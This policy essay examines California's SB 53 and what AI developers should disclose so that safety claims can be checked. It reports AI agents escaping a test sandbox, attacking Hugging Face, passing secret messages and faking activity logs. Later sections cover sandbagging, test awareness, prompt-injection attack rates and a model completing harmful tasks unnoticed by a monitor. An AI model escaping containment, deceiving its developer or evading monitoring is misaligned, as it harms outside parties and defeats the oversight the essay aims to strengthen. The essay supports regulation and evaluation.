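The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 required it to publish and follow. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required at that risk level, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

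These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people testing it, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that a developer needs them only when this risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

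OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including an internal safety advisory group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

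OpenAI treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. OpenAI also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but concluded that the related safeguards were unnecessary. The evidence against it may have been stronger, but readers can't judge whether the same reasoning should have applied to autonomy without knowing what OpenAI would have counted as a positive result.

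It was also unclear which safeguards OpenAI had in place. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented the required ones, and an outsider can say little more than that from public documents. An auditor could have checked the company's records to see whether the safeguards were running when OpenAI released the model.

The legal position depends on which part of SB 53 the state would use. The law prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI could use its claim of ambiguity as a defense there. The law also penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own" framework, with no good-faith exemption, though a court would still have to decide what the framework meant.

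California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had followed the same part of its framework, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

The dispute showed one benefit of requiring companies to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project could make a specific allegation without inside information, and OpenAI had to respond by explaining how it interpreted its own rule. Before SB 53, the group could have accused the company only of breaking a voluntary promise. But the law lets companies write and change their own rules, provided they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Midas founder Tyler Johnston described the requirement as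 "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then communicate honestly about it and follow it. Outsiders will find it harder to catch a company breaking vague commitments than precise ones.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could hack. Arnold and Llerena explain that the researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a "sandbox", a computing environment without internet access. AI agents running on the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents appear to have been looking for information to help them with the test.

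Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had let METR investigate only an agreed period and set of questions.

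SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury.
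4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack does not seem to fit any of the first three. It was a cyberattack by a model that had escaped its developer's control, which is the kind of conduct the law associates with catastrophe, but there were no reports of injuries or of anything close to $1 billion in damage.

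The fourth is harder to exclude. In their July analysis of the attack, Arnold and Llerena said that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log that the developer uses for monitoring looks very much like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring.

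The law's exception for tests probably doesn't apply either, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it was meant to produce an attack on a real company.

The remaining requirement, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet, is that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack caused limited financial damage and no physical injury, far less harm than the disasters in the law's definition. But hundreds of agents had worked together to attack an outside company without their developer noticing in time to stop them. Someone could reasonably argue that this made a future catastrophe look more likely.

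California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, decided otherwise. On August 10, before METR published its evidence about the faked logs, the office's deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Under the agency's reading of the law, OpenAI did not have to report the attack, though the fourth category could be read differently.

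The definition may also require officials to know whether a model deceived its developer, and how dangerous its behavior was, before they can decide whether an incident is reportable. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports are meant to establish these facts, so a law should not require anyone to know them before filing a report.

The New York and Illinois laws use the same four categories. If they had been in force, their shorter 72-hour deadline would have mattered only if the attack was reportable. The EU code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches that doesn't require death or injury, so the attack would fit its wording more easily. It is less clear how far the code applies to a test on a company's own computers involving an unreleased model.

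Even a report under SB 53 might have given officials little information. California's form must ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list many other facts officials would need, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, and whether there had been earlier warning signs. Outsiders learned more from OpenAI's voluntary account than they would have from a minimal mandatory report, and the public would not have seen the mandatory report because California exempts incident reports from its public records law.

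### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public by claiming that its test environments were secure and its monitoring robust. According to the state, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

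The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms.

The figure of 80 is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted and how many tests it ran. Eighty losses of control would be about 8 percent of 1,000 test runs, but 0.008 percent of a million. It is also unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face counts as one loss of control or as several hundred, one for each agent that took part. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden website might count the same as one that broke into a hospital's database.

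The figure also doesn't show whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own agents gained unauthorized access to outside systems, but a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, repayment of money people and organizations lost, and a court order against the alleged unfair practices. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the state's emergency office had said the attack was not reportable, and a civil penalty is the only remedy SB 53 gives the attorney general,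 whether a developer has broken the disclosure rules or its own safety framework. The older laws also let the state ask a court to change how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its research safeguards. It said that every major AI lab had found similar problems and that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state's account of the subpoenas contradicts this, and the court has not yet decided who is right.

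The lawsuit suggests that a subpoena is a poor substitute for a regular filing. The state had to learn of the incidents before it could ask about them, and then had to argue with the company about what to hand over. If developers had to keep a standard log of such incidents, the attorney general could at least ask for a particular record and see whether it was missing.

### What a transparency rating measures

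*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover how companies build their models and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the decline may come from changes in the index, because the 2025 edition added indicators and rated several companies for the first time. Differences between companies' scores within one edition are easier to interpret, because all of them were rated on the same indicators.

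*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks, the documents that SB 53 now requires, with 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Common gaps included having no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no specified capability level at which the company would pause development.

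A low score means that the company has not made a commitment in public, or has made it too vaguely to check. A rating that gave credit only for unambiguous triggers might have drawn attention to the disputed passage in OpenAI's framework before the company had to apply it to GPT-5.3-Codex. Ratings can also show whether companies weaken their commitments when they revise a framework.

But neither kind of rating can establish whether a company does what its documents describe. Suppose one company writes, "We monitor every test continuously and can stop it within a minute," and another writes, "We monitor our tests." The first should get a higher score because its claim is more specific, and it would get the same score even if it had switched off its monitoring system. California alleges something similar about OpenAI, calling the company's public assurances about its sandboxes and monitoring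 misleading.

Ratings can also understate a company's precautions, since it may not publish all of them. They also give companies a reason to write fuller documents, which costs much less than improving the safeguards. To check the documents, someone has to compare them with other evidence, as New York's auditors did with hospitals' filings.

### Is SB 53 a useful first step?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most developed defense of the California approach. It argues that governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose evidence about those practices. Officials can then use that evidence to write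 better laws.

On this view, weak requirements in the first law are acceptable if the law produces enough information to improve the next one. The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for this argument, because lawmakers most needed to learn from that kind of event and the reporting system did not capture it. Singer and colleagues do say that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

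They also say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The text of SB 53 gives less support for that. The Office of Emergency Services can receive summaries and review incident reports, but the law does not expressly allow it to inspect a developer's test records or repeat its tests. The attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, though the lawsuit against OpenAI shows that this can be slow and contested.

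The Carnegie report has close ties to SB 53 and to the companies it covers. Singer also co-wrote the study by Bommasani and colleagues that helped inspire the law. One of the Carnegie writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, while a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These ties give the group unusual knowledge of how the law works, but they also make independent assessments more valuable.

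Arnold and Llerena want the next laws to cover more incidents, including events that reveal dangerous new abilities or security failures even if nobody has been hurt, and to let agencies adjust the list as they learn. They also want more information about models that developers use only internally. To limit the burden, they suggest that a company could send a short notice first and provide the details after it has dealt with the emergency. For less urgent matters, it could report periodically instead of rushing an assessment before each release.

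This seems a sensible way to divide the burden. A short notice takes a company little work, so the law can require one for a wide range of events, including many that turn out not to matter. Detailed reports take much more work and could be limited to serious cases. An agency would still need enough expert staff to identify those cases.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Some members of Congress had opposed it because they considered its concerns hypothetical. One of them, Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that he did not regret his opposition and that the federal government was better placed to regulate AI. Nobody can know whether auditors would have noticed the weaknesses in OpenAI's sandbox, but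 they would have had a legal right to examine the company's safety practices before the attack.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A developer that voluntarily discloses an incident attracts criticism that quieter competitors avoid, so it may benefit from a rule that requires them to disclose theirs.

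California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due from January 1, 2027, will go to the governor and the legislature. It will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The office does not have to include incidents it considers below the threshold. Unless the office changes its reading of the law, the summary could leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

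## Which facts would let an evaluator check a safety claim?

The new state laws make developers summarize their risk assessments, but they don't list the facts a summary has to include. One way to write that list is to take the claims developers make and work out what an evaluator would need in order to catch a false one. Most safety claims are of five kinds:

| Claim | Fields | What an evaluator could check | How the claim could still mislead |
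|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability is below a threshold | Threshold and the date the developer set it; test and its version; model version; safeguards on or off; tools, time and spending allowed; distinct tasks, attempts, excluded runs and successes; human scores on the same test; signs that the model knew it was in a test | Whether chance could explain the result; whether the test gives the same result when repeated | The test is too easy or measures the wrong skill |
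| A safeguard resists misuse | Version and settings of the safeguard; the attackers' skill, time and access; success rate per attempt and per scenario; which model answered; harmless requests blocked | How the risk grows with repeated attempts; whether the same attack works on the released product | Real attackers are better than the test attackers |
| Internal deployment is supervised | Tasks the models do; how long they work without a person; share of activity monitored; share of changes that people review; the monitor's misses and false alarms in tests | Whether the amount of review matches the amount of work; whether the monitor catches planted cases | Reviewers approve work without understanding it |
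| The company followed its framework | Framework version; each requirement the model triggered; when and how the company met it; who approved the decision; exceptions | Whether dates and internal records match the claim | The framework is weak or vague |
| Incidents are rare | Definition; number by severity, including near misses; number of runs; share monitored; who found each incident and when | The rate, and whether it is changing | A company that looks less finds less |

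Every filing would also need basic information, such as its date and whether the company or an outsider produced each figure. Some of these facts would help attackers or competitors, so who should see each field is a separate question.

### Claims that a model is below a danger threshold

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can do 50 percent of the tasks in a test, and the model scores 46 percent. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tasks. A common approximation for the 95 percent interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, is:

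interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. With 50 tasks, the interval runs from about 32 to 60 percent, so the model could easily be over the threshold. With 1,000 tasks, it runs from about 43 to 49 percent, and the claim looks sound.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which they may not be. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic described one of its test suites as many similar variants of three core scenarios. A thousand runs of a suite like that would measure the model's behavior in those three scenarios very precisely but reveal little about its behavior in other scenarios. The filing therefore needs the number of distinct tasks as well as the number of attempts at each.

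Small tests also cause false alarms. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for summarizing test results, uses a fixed 5 percent threshold to flag conflicting reports of the same test, and ignores sampling error. If two honest evaluators each gave the same model 50 fresh tasks of the same kind, their results would trigger the flag more often than not.

A developer can also exploit chance by repeating a test. A model that is exactly at the 50 percent threshold would score 46 percent or less on a 50-task test about a third of the time. If the developer ran the test five times, the chance of at least one such score would be 87 percent. The developer could then accurately report only that score and give a false impression, unless the filing had to list all five runs.

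Excluded runs cause a similar problem, even when there is a good reason to exclude them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of the same model. Fable is public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted users. In two tests of whether the model could do something harmful without a monitor noticing, Anthropic left out attempts that produced errors. This is normal practice, but the number of errors matters. Suppose a developer makes 100 attempts, 20 crash and 16 of the other 80 succeed. The reported success rate is 20 percent, but if the crashed runs had finished, the rate across all 100 could have been anywhere from 16 to 36 percent. Crashes may also be more common on the longest and hardest tasks, so the remaining 80 attempts may not be typical.

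The model tested is often slightly different from the one the company releases. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, records whether the final safety tests used the released version. There can be good reasons to test a different one. Anthropic ran several of its biological weapons tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual safeguards, because the finished model tended to refuse the tasks.

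But the substitute also refused or underperformed occasionally, and Anthropic suspected that it was weaker at scientific reasoning than the finished model. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence in the results. Someone who read only the card's summary would not have known about the substitution, because Anthropic wrote there that all the evaluations in the section used the final version. A separate "model version" field for each test would have prevented the confusion.

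*Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how the model was elicited is only a claim about one test setup. It cites 2024 work by METR, which found that on some tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version.

One of Anthropic's biology tests shows how test conditions can change a single model's results. Mythos 5.1 had to predict how RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. In the basic version, it had two hours. In another, it had 24 hours, twice as much text to work with and graded reports from eight earlier attempts by an older model, and it did better on every measure. Both results are valid, but the second is more relevant to what a patient, well-funded group could do with the model, and a developer that reported only the first would understate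 this.

Finally, the developer needs to set the threshold before it sees the result. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but the second would apply equally to a reassuring score. If the developer had to file in advance what each range of scores would mean, readers could tell whether it doubted the test beforehand or only after seeing a high score.

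### Signs that the model knew it was in a test

An AI model that detects a test might behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's cars did, or hide what it can do. Unlike the cars, it could do this without anyone programming it to.

Anthropic did not publish the full results of the Haiku 4.5 test suite. In all three scenarios, the model often said that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. That distrust was probably justified, but outsiders got neither the full results nor the evidence that they were unreliable, and a filing could include both.

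The simplest field is the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested, with separate results for runs with and without a mention. Suppose a model misbehaved in 28 of 1,000 runs, or 2.8 percent. It mentioned the test in 800 runs and misbehaved in eight of them, or 1 percent. In the other 200 runs, it misbehaved 20 times, or 10 percent. The 10 percent rate may be a better guide to real use, but it could be too high if the scenarios that look least like tests are also the most tempting.

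Models don't always mention it when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, an early version of the model gave a user emotional support over many months. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a scored exercise. The translations may be inaccurate, but they are a reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one. A filing therefore needs to state how the developer checked for test awareness.

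Developers also check for sandbagging, which is when a model does badly on a test on purpose. Anthropic had another model review 500 randomly chosen transcripts from automated biology tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and found no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. This is useful evidence against frequent sandbagging, but if 1 percent of the cybersecurity transcripts contained it, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5 percent of the time, even if the reviewing model never made a mistake.

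### The STREAM standard, and how much developers report

The most detailed proposal for reporting this kind of test is STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits. It covers standardized tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects such as cybersecurity. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

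1. **Relevance.** What danger the test relates to, which results would rule it in or out, and a sample question.
2. **Construction and grading.** How many questions there are, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was.
3. **Elicitation.** The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to get the best performance.
4. **Performance.** Typical and best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty and results under other conditions.
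5. **Comparison.** How people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
6. **Interpretation.** What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long it had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed.

A report can satisfy a criterion fully, partly or not at all. For example, a developer gets partial credit for saying whether a test provides strong evidence about a dangerous capability. For full credit, it also has to give the scores that would count as evidence either way and say whether it chose them before running the test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can still get credit by showing it to an independent body, as long as the report includes a statement from that body about it.

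STREAM rates only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for carefully describing a bad one. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM also counts only what is in the report, so a developer can't get credit for a human comparison that appears in someone else's paper.

Three of STREAM's creators used it to grade reports from spring 2025 in Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose reports with a lot of detail for the time and showed their assessments to the companies before publishing. The table gives the largest number of applicable criteria that each report met at least partly for any one test:

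| Report | Best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

These are the best cases, and OpenAI met only eight of 22 criteria for another of its tests. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met partly or fully in at least one of the three reports, so most of the items were clearly possible to report. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what result would have disproved the conclusion.

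Two of the omissions changed what a reader would have concluded. OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 a virology test that required choosing one correct answer, and both scored 59 percent. When the test's creators later used their recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Someone reading OpenAI's report would have thought that virology skills had stopped improving, but the easier format probably failed to detect the improvement.

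Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which favored the model in that comparison. Even so, evidence that a model performs as well as experts is more alarming than evidence that it is somewhat better than the last Gemini.

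The companies have released many models since then, and reporting may have improved. Anthropic's September 2026 card includes several items STREAM asks for, such as the scores it would consider notable on its biology tests and human participants' results on one of them. But a newer review by the Norwegian research center Simula still found that outsiders often can't check the main results. The review compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the previous versions, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

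According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, several of the strongest results depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. The reviewers found similar practices at the other companies and thought Anthropic disclosed more than the others on some points. They also complained that Anthropic had put bad news under reassuring headlines. For example, outside testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Standard fields would help because an evaluator could find the number without relying on the company's summary.

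### Claims that a safeguard resists misuse

Suppose testers attack a safeguard 300 times and never get through. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, testers would still see no successes about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore can't exclude a safeguard failure rate of nearly 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would have almost a 10 percent chance of getting through (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096).

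This calculation is too optimistic for determined attackers, because their attempts aren't independent. They learn from failures, share what works and look for the weakest point. Once they find an attack that works, they can reuse it, and their success rate may go from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Three hundred failures with the same old attacks would therefore be poor evidence about what a creative attacker could do on the next attempt.

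Anthropic's tests of "prompt injection" show how far real results can be from independence. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. The security company Gray Swan gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and later repeated the test with a stronger attacker. Anthropic reported the results for Fable 5.1 with and without an extra layer of detection:

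| Attacker | Extra detection | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Original | Yes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger | No | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger | Yes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

If each attempt had independently had a 2.05 percent chance of success, the original attacker would have broken into about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It broke into only 18 and never into the other 22, so its success rate must have varied between scenarios, and the 2.05 percent average describes neither group well. An evaluator needs the rate per attempt to see how often attacks work and the rate per scenario to see how many scenarios have a weakness.

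The stronger attacker's results are a good reason to include the attacker's skill and training in the filing. The model and scenarios were the same, but the success rate without extra detection rose from 9 to 57 percent. Anthropic notes that both attackers had trained on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually can't do, and could try 200 times without being stopped. The results may therefore exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, but they are still more informative than a list of old attacks that the model's developers have already seen.

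The test also mostly measured a different model. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a request related to hacking, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the original attacker's test without extra detection, the older model handled 95 percent of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369, and no attack on those succeeded, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.8 percent. These requests may also have been easier to resist, because the safeguards had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking.

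Users get whichever model answers, so the combined result is the relevant one for them. The separate results matter more for checking whether Fable 5.1 is more robust than its predecessor. The fields should let evaluators calculate both.

Anthropic's card also corrects a mistake in previous cards. Some results were supposed to come from models answering without extended reasoning, but a change in a default setting had left it on. Gray Swan found and fixed the error. If developers had to file the settings recorded by the test software, outsiders might spot such mistakes, and the developer could correct the affected entries without anyone searching through hundreds of pages.

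A safeguard can also resist misuse by refusing nearly everything. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards block some harmless requests as a precaution. A filing should include the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, measured at the same settings used in the attack tests. Otherwise a developer could file attack results from a strict version that it would never sell.

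### Claims that internal deployment is supervised

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures about internal deployment, which outsiders can't observe. The disclosures cover any model that does sensitive work for its developer, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use the same model. Leaving out released models would miss much of the risk, because they can still harm the developer's own systems.

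Their list has four categories:

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose | Main risk of disclosing it | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests related to AI research; share of internal computing they use | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Delay publication or give rounded figures |
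| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that experts review | Competitors learn how the company works; bad publicity | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and approval rules; how the company tested them; results of tests for misbehavior | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn where the weaknesses are | Publish a redacted version and share the rest securely |
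| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; what happens after a warning sign | Companies avoid examining themselves in case they have to disclose the results | Keep some reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues think the benefits generally outweigh the risks, and they propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They suggest that companies unwilling to disclose everything start with four items: which worrying behaviors they monitor and how they would respond, how their internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process human experts review.

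They did not estimate how much time and staff the reports would require. They expect most of the work to go into the first report, when a company has to inventory its internal models, and expect later reports to reuse material the company already produces. This is plausible for a company that already writes long system cards, but less so if the inventory changes every week. They acknowledge that significant changes could be frequent enough to make developers rush.

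Charnock and colleagues also recognize that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because the reports would leave a written record that regulators could use later. But some factories' toxic release reports were inaccurate even though they also left a written record.

Most of the proposed items are open-ended questions, and a company could answer "What safety mitigations are in place?" with a paragraph that would fit any competitor. The share of changes that experts review is the most useful of the four priority items because an auditor can check that number against the company's records. Suppose models make 10,000 changes to a training system and 20 contain a serious flaw. If experts review a random 2 percent of the changes, they have about a one in three chance of seeing at least one flawed change. If they review 20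 percent, the chance is about 99 percent.

Reviewers can look at a flawed change and miss the flaw. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, would require developers to report on the quality of human review as well as the amount. The test includes whether people can intervene before the company uses a model's work, whether they have enough information, and whether the volume and speed of the work let them assess it properly. An evaluator could roughly check the last point by dividing the hours reviewers spent by the number of changes they approved, and an average of ten seconds per change would be hard to defend.

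ARI prefers measurements that an auditor can verify, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work, and would accept companies' own estimates only to supplement them. Recent experience supports this preference. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. But Anthropic thought overall research progress had less than doubled, and METR suspected the staff's estimates were too high.

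Disclosures need separate fields for the quality of automated monitoring. In one test, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to do an ordinary software job while secretly completing a harmful task. Another model, given the instructions Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal traffic, read everything and looked for signs of trouble. Anthropic searched for the instructions to Mythos 5.1 that made it hardest to catch. In the setting where Mythos 5.1 did best, it completed the harmful task unnoticed in about 22 percent of attempts.

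That figure makes the monitor look better than it was. Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task in only about half of its attempts, so the monitor missed roughly 40 to 50 percent of the completed ones. This second percentage is the better measure of the monitor, because a failed attempt doesn't show what the monitor would have caught. Neither percentage describes normal work at Anthropic, where nobody is coaching the model to avoid detection and other controls can block it. But both numbers, along with the monitor's false alarm rate, would make a statement that "we monitor all internal use" much easier to interpret.

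State law doesn't require any of this. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the confidential summaries that California and New York require don't have to include the underlying test data.

### Claims that the company followed its framework

To check whether a company followed its framework, an evaluator needs more than the published text. They also need to know which requirements applied to a particular model and what the company did about them. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about these two points in their dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

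For each requirement that a model triggered, the developer would file the requirement's exact wording, evidence of compliance, the date and the person responsible. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's behavior before deploying it widely inside the company. An auditor could check that claim by using the company's records to compare when the tests finished with when most employees got access.

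If a company decided that a requirement did not apply, it would have to give the reason in its filing, along with the result that would have changed the decision. Companies would also have to report exceptions. A framework that lets senior managers waive a safeguard isn't necessarily bad, but an evaluator would view a company that had used the waiver for its last five models very differently from one that had never used it.

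Some framework thresholds are hard to turn into disclosure fields. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has likely caused AI progress to accelerate dramatically. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the researchers who had been using it. The company also measures the pace of its research, but it redacted many of those measurements from its public risk report.

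A threshold like this requires judgment, but Anthropic did give one number that outsiders could use. It has an internal test in which a model has to find the causes of problems that the company's engineers once solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. A lower score is therefore evidence that a model has not reached that part of the threshold. If a later model scored 90 percent and Anthropic still concluded that it had not reached that part, the company would need to explain why.

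METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had ten business days of access to the model, scores from 212 tests, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold, so its conclusion should not be read as confirmation that Anthropic had followed its framework. A filing that lists an outside assessment should therefore include the question the assessors were asked to answer.

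Even a complete record can't establish that the company's rules are good enough. ARI would leave that decision permanently to the government.

### Claims that incidents are rare

The more than 80 incidents that California alleges at OpenAI mean little without a denominator, and it has to be the right one. Consider two hypothetical developers that use the same definition of an incident:

| | Developer C | Developer D |
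|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 80 | 8 |
| Agent runs | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of runs monitored | 100% | 10% |
| Incidents per 100,000 monitored runs | 4 | 80 |

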